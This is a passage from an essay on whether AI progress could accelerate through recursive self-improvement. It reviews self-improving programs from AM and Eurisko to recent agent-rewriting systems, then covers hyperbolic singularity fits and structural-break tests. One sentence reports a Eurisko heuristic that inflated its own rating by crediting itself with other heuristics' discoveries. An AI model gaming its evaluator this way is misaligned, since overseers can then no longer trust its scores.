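| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | No limit |

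If the score counts doublings and every round takes equally long, a loop gain of 1 produces the steady trend of a stationary noise model, and progress accelerates only if the loop gain is above 1. After three rounds, the totals for loop gains of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only about 20%, so a short experiment can't easily distinguish them.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) explored mathematics. It started with elementary ideas about sets and many heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to investigate, and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes before it stalled. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes the stall to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

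Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify its own heuristics. This turned out to be much harder than modifying mathematical concepts. As Lenat and Brown explain, AM represented each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code slightly. Because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics, a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one. Heuristics are not closely related to Lisp, so small changes to their code almost always produced nonsense. Lenat had to design a new language for heuristics before Eurisko could make progress. The programs' early success therefore depended on a match between the language and the subject, and a person had to supply that match again for each new kind of object.

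Eurisko is best known for winning a national tournament in 1981 of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports that it won easily, using principles it had discovered "with some help from its inventor". It won again the next year under changed rules. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a forum discussion, reports that Lenat took 60% of the credit and gave Eurisko 40%. A commenter there suspects that even 40% is too generous, since Lenat was promoting the program. Two tournament wins also can't show whether Eurisko's later heuristics were better than its first ones at producing new heuristics.

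In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) looked back on the excitement about AM and observed that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

### Searching for better networks and training rules

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) made it popular. In their version, one network proposes designs for another. The program trains each design, measures its accuracy and uses the result to make better proposals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the technique in *Automating AI Research* (2026) as an early version of letting AI decide which experiments to run.

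The searches found good networks, but it was unclear how much the search method had contributed. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) by picking designs at random from the same set of possibilities. The random picks did about as well as a leading search method on two standard tests, so most of the benefit must have come from the set of possible designs, which people had chosen. A loop built on this technique would have had a low loop gain, because even a much better search method could have found little that random choice missed.

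Learned optimisers automate a different part of AI research. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to do this, though they still needed a conventional optimiser to train that network. Ord counts this work among the first minor examples of AI automating AI research.

Metz and colleagues removed that dependence in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021). They started with a population of random optimisers and used them to train one another, keeping the ones that did best. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimisers got better at training one another. This is self-improvement with increasing returns, at least for a while. But an optimiser only adjusts weights. It can't gather data or design a better network, so the network and data limit what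 even a perfect optimiser can achieve.

### Programs that rewrite the code around a model

Most of the recent self-improving programs leave the language model unchanged and rewrite its harness, the code that controls its prompts, tools, memory and sequence of steps. The model usually does the rewriting.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that asks a language model for several improved versions of some code and returns the best. They then ran the program on its own code. Average performance on a difficult pattern-finding problem rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

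Zelikman and colleagues also tested an improver from the fourth round on five problems that hadn't been used to develop it. It scored 75.1% on one logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original improver, but only 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, where the original scored 20.6%. They caution that an improver that does better on other problems isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

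The Darwin Gödel Machine was the first of these programs to test that question with a control. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a deliberately simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants, and has it study its own failures and add a feature to its code. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

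In the control experiment, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the modifications. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off below those of the full system. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements than the original agent. It doesn't show that each generation was better at this than the last, which a loop gain above 1 would require.

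*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target or speeding up an algorithm. It keeps a rewrite only if the agent's average score on hidden data goes up, and every version gets the same budget. In an 8-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not covered by the tasks used to select rewrites.

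The first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, and the other five took 79 more. The human-made agent did all the rewriting in this run. To test whether an improved agent would be better at rewriting, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the rewriting in three runs and the human-made agent in charge of three others, all starting from the same code. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent seemed to reach that level faster, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

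Both averages are also very close to the original run's 0.778. Different improvers working for different lengths of time reached about the same level, which suggests that the unchanging models and tasks limited the gains.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which makes seven separate changes to the same agent in each round, inspects the code and combines the changes that seem compatible. Along the way, it checks that candidates run properly but doesn't test them on coding tasks. Over three runs, ELITE raised the average score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, from 60.0% to 85.6%.

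One run was published in enough detail to estimate a loop gain. The first accepted update took the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four took it to 86.7%. If the gains shrank by a constant factor, the loop gain was about 0.19. Converting the percentages to the logistic scale that ECI uses raises the estimate only to about 0.26. The later five-point gain was only three tasks out of 60, so the true loop gain could easily be higher or lower. Six of the seven changes in the first successful round were each enough to raise the score to at least 76.7%, which suggests that the starting agent had a weakness that was easy to fix.

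Not every run follows this pattern. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting harness, ELITE's first accepted update let the agent solve one more task than the original, the next two updates added four more, and the last three added two. These results don't fit a constant loop gain, though they also come from a small number of tasks.

### Programs that change the model or its training

A better harness gets more out of a model without changing the model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, has improved the training of Gemini itself. It keeps a population of programs, has Gemini alter the better ones and scores the results automatically. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent made one important kernel, a small routine that the chips run repeatedly, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

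The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that. Training computing power has recently grown so fast that a 1% saving equals only two or three days of growth. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used routine by as much as 32.5% and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. The time it saves engineers may matter more, since Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

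Less optimized systems leave more room for improvement. According to Google Cloud, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its models. Google DeepMind (2026) reports roughly a fourfold speed-up for models that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, uses in simulations. Both examples come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, and neither improved AlphaEvolve itself.

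A more direct approach is to let a model edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and to its graded answers on math problems. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and then test it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

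That edit changed one setting by the same amount in many of the model's layers, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit. The model may have learned no new mathematics, and this fix can't help further once answers fit within the limit. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions under this protocol. Accuracy rose with each of the other three edits, but every session started from the original weights. Because no edited model went on to edit itself, the experiment doesn't measure a loop gain.

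The smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model made changes that damaged it, then withdrew them. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### Why the gains level off

Each of these programs contains at least one important part that it never improves.

| Program | Parts that stay fixed | Was the improved version better at improving? |
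|---|---|---|
| AM | Heuristics | It couldn't change them |
| Eurisko | Language for heuristics, and Lenat's guidance | Unknown |
| Architecture search | Set of possible designs, search method | Not tested |
| Self-trained optimisers | Network designs, data | Yes, for a while |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Language model | Unclear, though gains continued for three rounds with GPT-4 |
| AlphaEvolve | Scoring program, search method | Not tested |
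| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model, rules for choosing agents | Yes, compared with a very simple agent |
| AIDE² | Language models, tasks, acceptance rule | Inconclusive |
| ELITE | Language model, validity checks | Not tested directly |
| Self-rewriting model | Original weights at the start of each session | Not tested |

A fixed part limits the total gain because improvements elsewhere can only make better use of it. For the harness programs, the main fixed part is the language model, whose knowledge and reasoning would stay the same even with a perfect harness. Developers have begun to let programs change other parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that proposes changes. Another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic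 Systems* (2026). This measures the ability to improve more directly than the agent's own score does. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, so the rating method made little difference there.

AlphaEvolve's kernel shows a different limit, which is that a program may work on only a small share of the whole process.

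The evaluator, the test that decides which changes to keep, can also fail. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a heuristic that rose to the top of Eurisko's ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Modern systems can overfit in subtler ways. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to select agents by their scores on some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, it reached 91.7% on that benchmark, but its Polyglot score fell to 62%, below the 64% it had started with. Removing even the basic checks that a new agent runs properly eliminated the entire gain.

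Noise is another problem. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a version that passes by luck becomes the starting point for all later versions. The problem gets worse as gains shrink, because a small real improvement is harder to tell from a lucky score.

An evaluator, like any benchmark, can also become too easy to measure further improvement, and somebody then has to write a harder test. So far, people have done most of that work. In AlphaEvolve, the user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

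### The record as a base rate

None of these ten programs and families of programs has kept accelerating. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability of success by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. By that rule, the next program has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of continuing to accelerate. Researchers tend to publish what works, so a complete list would probably include even more programs that failed to keep accelerating.

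But several of the ten never let an improved version make the next improvement, so they couldn't have taken off. On a generous count, six programs did allow this: Eurisko, the self-trained optimisers, the Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ELITE and, in its ignition test, AIDE². With six trials and no takeoffs, Laplace's rule gives the next such program a 1 in 8 chance of taking off, or about 13%. Six trials are also too few to rule out a much higher chance. If every such program had a 39% chance of taking off, all six would still fail about 5% of the time.

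A more serious objection is that none of these programs could do most of the tasks in AI research. Clark puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at about four minutes in 2023, the year of the Self-Taught Optimizer, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in 2026. In an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up the training code for a small language model, the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. Clark concludes that AI can now automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but is unsure how much of the more creative research it can do.

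The experiments also suggest that the loop works better with more capable models. The same procedure improved the Self-Taught Optimizer with GPT-4 but made it worse with GPT-3.5, and only the largest model in Fan and colleagues' experiment improved itself. Failure with a weak model is therefore poor evidence about how a more capable one would perform.

The programs from 2026 are harder to dismiss because some of them used very capable models. In AIDE², Claude Opus 4.7 directed the rewrites, but the improved agent still showed no clear advantage at making improvements. That experiment held the models fixed, however, whereas an AI company can train a new one. People have kept AI progress going partly by replacing whatever had stopped improving, for example with a larger model or a harder benchmark. A system that could do this itself would escape the limits that stopped the earlier programs.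 *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that existing studies have not yet turned progress on research tasks into lasting gains in the ability to do research and improve.

How much these six failures should change a forecast depends on how likely the programs were to fade even if full automation could sustain an acceleration. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% belief that it could. If each program had a 95% chance of fading anyway, because it could change so little of the process, the six failures lower that belief only to 42%. If each had a 50% chance of fading, they lower it to about 1.5%. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since five of the six programs left the language model unchanged or had none, and the sixth, the self-trained optimisers, could change only the training rule.

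## Fitting curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

Most experiments with self-improving programs ended after a few rounds. Population, economic output and computing performance have much longer records, and each has at times grown faster as it got larger. Since 1960, researchers have fitted these records with curves that reach infinity at a particular date. If AI progress is accelerating in the same way, such a curve might show how soon that progress will become very fast.

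### The curve and the test

The simplest curve of this kind is the hyperbola

y = a + b/(t₀ − t).

Here t₀ is the date of the singularity, b sets the scale, and a is a constant, often zero. If a is 0, b is 100 and t₀ is year 10, then y is 10 in year 0, 20 in year 5, 40 in year 7.5 and 80 in year 8.75. In this example, y doubles each time half of the remaining time passes.

A forecaster can check for this pattern by plotting the proportional growth rate against the level, which doesn't require guessing t₀. In the example, the growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t), which equals y/b. It is 10% a year when y is 10 and 20% when y is 20, so the points lie on a rising straight line, whereas exponential growth would give a flat one.

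This hyperbola is the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2. Other exponents bend the line, but it becomes straight again if both axes are logarithmic, and its slope is then r − 1. The slope and the current growth rate give the date:

time left = 1 / ((r − 1) × current growth rate).

With growth of 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away if r is 2, 100 years away if r is 1.5, and 500 years away if r is 1.1. Small errors in the slope therefore change the date a lot. Measurement errors also bias the slope downward, because when an observation is too high, the growth that follows it looks too slow.

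### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made the best-known forecast of this kind. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species because the animals compete, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted

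N = K/(t₀ − t)^p.

The fitted exponent p was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes the curve almost exactly a hyperbola, and the fitted date was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the data by only 7%. The paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. According to Time, von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The paper was partly an argument for birth control.

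Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, so the estimate seemed to be converging.

The forecast did well for decades. Umpleby, who has followed the debate, lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. But the formula gives about 54 billion people for mid-2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion.

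The problem was visible much earlier in the growth rate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell, but the formula required it to keep rising and reach 3% by 1994. Population stayed on schedule for another quarter of a century only because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. A change in the growth rate can therefore take a long time to show up in a chart of levels.

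### Why growth might rise with size

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the pattern. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) summarises it. Each person has some chance of finding a useful idea, so technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people. Better technology produces more food, and for most of history the extra food supported more people instead of making each person richer. Population therefore grew in step with technology, so the population's growth rate was also proportional to its size.

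Kremer regressed the population growth rate on the population level, using estimates that went back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that the estimated slope, r − 1, was 1.22 (standard error 0.11) for data up to 1960, compared with the 1 that the theory predicts.

Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. While four regions (Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania) were cut off from one another, technology advanced faster in those with more people. The sample is small, and the regions differed in other ways, but this comparison tests the mechanism more directly than the shape of a curve does.

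### Putting the noise inside the equation

Kremer's regression adds a separate random error to each growth rate. This leaves out something important, because an epidemic that kills a tenth of the population also slows later growth, if growth depends on size. Roodman put the shocks inside the growth equation, which in simplified form is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock.

Here y is gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. B equals r − 1, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for steady losses such as wear and tear. A lucky century raises y and so speeds up growth in every later century, just as a lucky jump speeds up later research in the feedback model of AI.

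The model produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. When Roodman simulated 20 of them from 10,000 BCE, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE. Fitted to estimates of actual output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a B of 0.55, or r = 1.55. Projecting from 2019, it puts the median date of the singularity at 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

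The model also gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never reaches infinity. The probability is this low mostly because the form of the equation makes a singularity almost inevitable once the economy is large. It doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

A harder test is to fit the model only to earlier data and see whether it predicts what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories simulated from 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has been unusually low compared with the simulations. With r = 1.55, a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged less than 4% since 2000.

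Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and doesn't expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources to a related model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

### One curve or several eras

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has objected that the old data may show a few eras of growth, each with its own rate, instead of one continuous acceleration. A smooth curve fitted across the farming and industrial eras would then give no information about when the next era will begin, or whether one will.

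The early data are too weak to settle whether growth came in steps. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE. To fill the gaps between the few income estimates before 1500, he assumed that the logarithm of income grew in proportion to the logarithm of population, so the series may be smoother than actual growth was. He also tested the effect of errors by shifting all the figures up or down, ancient ones much more than recent ones, and the date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But shifting every figure in the same direction doesn't test for steps.

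Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found signs of distinct eras in population growth. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of population, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at t₀. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. The data before 1700 follow a much shallower line that would reach zero only in 3130. The slope roughly quadrupled around 1693, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000, the data bend away from the line.

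Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, in which families had fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then no longer produced extra people to find new ideas, which broke the feedback loop. AI systems that can do research could restore the loop, because extra output can pay for more of them. On this account, the long record supports the mechanism behind the feedback equation, but the date from an old fit doesn't apply to AI, because the new loop would have its own speed.

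### Six records from information technology

Computing has better data than ancient history and is closer to AI. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers data storage, transmission and calculation, each measured by raw performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The series include only technologies that set a record when they appeared, such as a storage device that was better than all earlier ones.

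The researchers fitted

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential, and if λ is negative, it reaches infinity at a finite date. The feedback exponent r is 1 − λ. The model also allowed errors close together in time to be correlated, since a run of good years could otherwise look like a bend in the trend. In all six series, λ was significantly below zero, so doubling times had been getting shorter.

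They then compared this hyperbolic curve with two alternatives that never reach infinity: a pair of exponentials joined at a break, with the break date fitted to the data, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. On a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the hyperbolic curve beat the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to choose a winner.

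Nagy and colleagues concluded that the singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. Their data are strong evidence against a constant growth rate but can't show whether the rate rose gradually or in one step. Epoch AI has similarly compared how well different curves fit AI data.

### Why the date keeps moving

Curves that give very different forecasts can be almost identical over a short record. Suppose a capability score starts at 0 and behaves like a logarithm of A, as ECI does. The table compares four curves that all reach 44.6 points in year 4. The three that accelerate also match each other in year 2.

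| Year | Exponential growth in A | Double exponential growth in A | Hyperbolic growth in A | Hyperbola fitted to the score itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 112 | 133 | 139 | 136 |
| 15 | 167 | 234 | 277 | 248 |
| 19 | 212 | 336 | 599 | 380 |
| Reaches infinity | Never | Never | Year 20 | Year 38 |

Over the first four years, the three accelerating curves stay within about 0.02 points of each other, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. Even the straight line of exponential growth stays within about 1.2 points of them. Fitting the hyperbola to the score instead of to A can nearly double the predicted time to the singularity, as the last two columns show.

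Noise makes the date even less certain. On the curve that reaches infinity in year 20, the yearly gain rises by about 0.6 points a year. If random shocks have a typical size of 3 points, an estimate of that rise from four yearly gains has a standard error of about 1.3 points. An estimate one standard error higher would put the singularity in about year 8, while an estimate one standard error lower would mean growth was slowing and there would be no singularity.

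Real forecasts have shifted in a similar way. Johansen and Sornette describe simple fits to world population as "highly degenerate", meaning that very different parameters fit almost equally well. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the fitted exponent p was 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively. According to the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, even a date near 2100 fits reasonably well if p is 1.17.

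| Fit | Data | r | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | 2.0 | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population to 1998 | 1.5 | 2078 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2.0 | 2030 |
| Roodman | Output to 2000 | 1.6 | 2031 |
| Roodman | Output to 2019 | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Roodman | Population to 2019 | About 1.5 | 2175 |

The two fits to economic output are the most informative because they use the same model. With data up to 2000, the estimated singularity was 31 years away. Nineteen years later, it was still 28 years away. If growth were hyperbolic, the estimated date would stay about the same as new data arrived. If growth were exponential, a forecaster who kept assuming the same r would get the same time left every year, so the date would move one year later each year. Roodman's date moved 16 years later in 19 years, which is much closer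 to the exponential pattern.

The projected date also depends on the data used. Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE and to use one figure per decade after 1950, which gives 2047. Starting a million years ago instead moves the date to 2041, and using annual data after 1950 as well moves it to 2060.

A fitted curve can still help forecast the next few years. In the example, the accelerating curves are within six points of each other in year 10, although their singularities range from year 20 to never. A short-term forecast depends mainly on the current growth rate and how fast it is changing, so a forecaster can use the curve without believing the date when it reaches infinity.

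### Adding oscillations to pin down the date

Johansen and Sornette tried to get a more precise date from the ups and downs around the trend. Didier Sornette is a physicist who studies abrupt changes such as earthquakes and stock market crashes. The model he uses for financial bubbles, the log-periodic power law, is

log price = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω log(t_c − t) + φ).

The critical date t_c is when the bubble should end. The term with B describes the overall acceleration. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as t_c approaches, because they are evenly spaced in log(t_c − t) rather than in time. Each peak is closer to t_c than the one before by a factor of e^(2π/ω). With ω = 6.3 the factor is 2.7, so peaks might come 20, 7.4, 2.7 and 1 months before t_c. If the waves are real, their spacing helps to estimate t_c.

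In a bubble, m is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, so the price reaches a finite peak at t_c and only its growth rate goes to infinity. Johansen and Sornette fitted world population itself instead of its logarithm and found a negative exponent, so that curve does reach infinity.

The extra term cut the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter of its previous size. But it added three parameters to a model of a short series, and two different solutions gave dates of 2056 and 2079. Johansen and Sornette refitted the model with a few data points added or removed and arrived at 2052 ± 10. That range excludes one refit, on data up to 1970, which gave a clearly different result.

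The model's record in finance is hard to judge. Johansen and Sornette list many successes, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the Nasdaq crash of 2000 and 21 bubbles in Latin American and Asian markets, but these are fits to crashes that had already happened. Judging the model also requires knowing how often the same pattern appeared and no crash followed.

Their forecast for American shares is a better test because they made it in advance. An extended version of the model, fitted to 210 years of the Dow Jones index, put t_c in 2053 and predicted that the index, then around 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index was still below 31,000 at the end of 2020.

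The model is also very flexible. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their fits because the parameters looked unreasonable, and kept five. They accepted only values of ω between 4.5 and 9. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, reports that ω is usually between 6 and 8 across very different bubbles, and that Sornette considers this evidence of a universal pattern. Some of that consistency could come from discarding fits with ω outside a chosen range.

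Runchey proposes fitting the model to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The appeal is that this would test the model's predictions that there is a critical date, that m is between 0 and 1, and that progress comes in bursts that get closer together. He suggests that AI companies might produce such bursts by alternating between races to release new models and pauses to train, test and raise money. If m were 1 and there were no waves, the model would reduce to METR's exponential trend.

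He has not fitted the model himself, and says METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters. Johansen and Sornette say it is "quite impossible" to fit the extended version they used for the Dow to a few hundred noisy points or fewer, and the time horizon series has far fewer than that.

Runchey also suggests that the time horizon would stop being a finite, meaningful number at the critical date, t_c, but the formula doesn't imply this. When m is between 0 and 1, the horizon is still finite at t_c, and only its growth rate is infinite.

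A missed date may not refute the theory behind it either. World population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's date, but they argued that the slowdown was compatible with their theory because friction and limited resources round off real singularities. To make such a theory testable, a forecaster would have to say in advance how much rounding to allow.

Sornette argues elsewhere that the largest events in many systems come from a separate mechanism that is absent in ordinary times, which is a reason not to rely on curves at all. Runchey therefore suggests that AI forecasters look for the conditions that would set off such a mechanism.

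### When reaching infinity is harmless

Even a correct forecast that a measure will reach infinity might describe an ordinary improvement. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks averages 1,000 tasks per failure. If it stops failing altogether, that average becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

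Ord considers METR's time horizon a somewhat similar measure. Suppose an AI agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, measured in human working time. Its horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is 0.69 divided by the hourly failure rate. The table shows how the horizon changes if the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year.

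| Year | Failures per hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 1 | 3% | 23 hours |
| 2 | 2% | 35 hours |
| 3 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 4 | 0% | Infinite |

This is exactly the hyperbola b/(t₀ − t), with t₀ in year 4. Nothing in the example speeds up AI research, and the failure rate falls by the same amount every year. A hyperbolic time horizon is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other measures accelerate too. Taking the logarithm of the horizon doesn't help, because it also goes to infinity in year 4.

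An infinite horizon would still be a major achievement, since an AI system could then handle tasks of the kind METR tests at any length. But Ord notes that the system might be worse than people at skills the tests don't cover, such as learning continually, learning from few examples, or creativity. Other systems could also be far better at the same kinds of tasks, by solving harder problems or using much less computing power. And a longer horizon doesn't make an AI system work faster, so even an infinite one wouldn't necessarily shorten the time it takes to build the next system.

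## Testing for a change in the growth rate

Fitting a hyperbola to a capability series requires assuming that growth accelerates along one particular curve. Tests for a structural break, which require weaker assumptions, compare the drift before and after some date and measure how often random shocks alone would produce a difference that large.

### When the date is known

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a change at a known date. It suits a forecaster who has chosen a date, such as the month when a company first let AI agents run its experiments, for reasons unrelated to the scores. If the series is a random walk with drift, the yearly gains vary independently around the drift, so the forecaster can test whether their average changed after that date.

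Suppose a series gained 8, 12, 9, 13 and 8 points in the five years before the date and 14, 17, 13, 16 and 15 points in the five years after it. The average gain rose from 10 to 15. Fitting a single average to all ten gains leaves a sum of squared errors, S, of 94.5. Giving each period its own average leaves errors of S₁ = 22 and S₂ = 10. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than luck would explain:

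F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)).

Here n is the number of gains and k is the number of parameters that can change, which is 1. F is then 62.5/4, or 15.6. If the drift had never changed and the shocks were normal, F would exceed 5.3 in 5% of such series and 15.6 in 0.4%. The forecaster can therefore reject a constant drift at the usual 5% level.

The probability that the drift stayed the same also depends on how likely a change was to begin with, so the 0.4% is not that probability. The F test assumes equal volatility in both periods. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends the Wald test, a related statistic that doesn't need this assumption.

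### When the date is unknown

More often, a forecaster picks a date because the chart seems to bend there. The threshold of 5.3 is then too low, because even a series with a constant drift will have some date at which luck makes the two sides look different. Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that researchers calculate the statistic at every candidate date and use the largest value. For the ten gains above, the results are:

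| Break after year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Donald Andrews derived general critical values for this search in 1993. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a 5% threshold of 3.79 for one parameter and a single date, and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of dates. The two drifts therefore have to differ by about 2.9 standard errors, instead of 1.9, to count as a break. A forecaster who searched but kept the lower threshold would find a false break in roughly 40% of long series.

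These thresholds are accurate only for long series. Multiplying the probability for the best date by the number of dates searched is a cruder correction that works at any length. In the example, the corrected probability is at most 7 × 0.42%, or about 3%, so the break is still significant.

Even about 200 observations can be too few for a reliable result. Hansen tested for a break in a seven-parameter equation for forecasting American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, and Andrews's method gave a 0.8% probability that chance would produce a value that high. When Hansen simulated data of the same length with no break, the probability was 10.6%, so the evidence was no longer significant.

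The date of a break is also uncertain. In the table, the statistic for a break after year 6 also exceeds 8.68. For the GDP equation, the best estimate was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while a more conservative one gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate. A longer record would not narrow the date much, because only the observations near a break help to locate it (Casini and Perron 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*).

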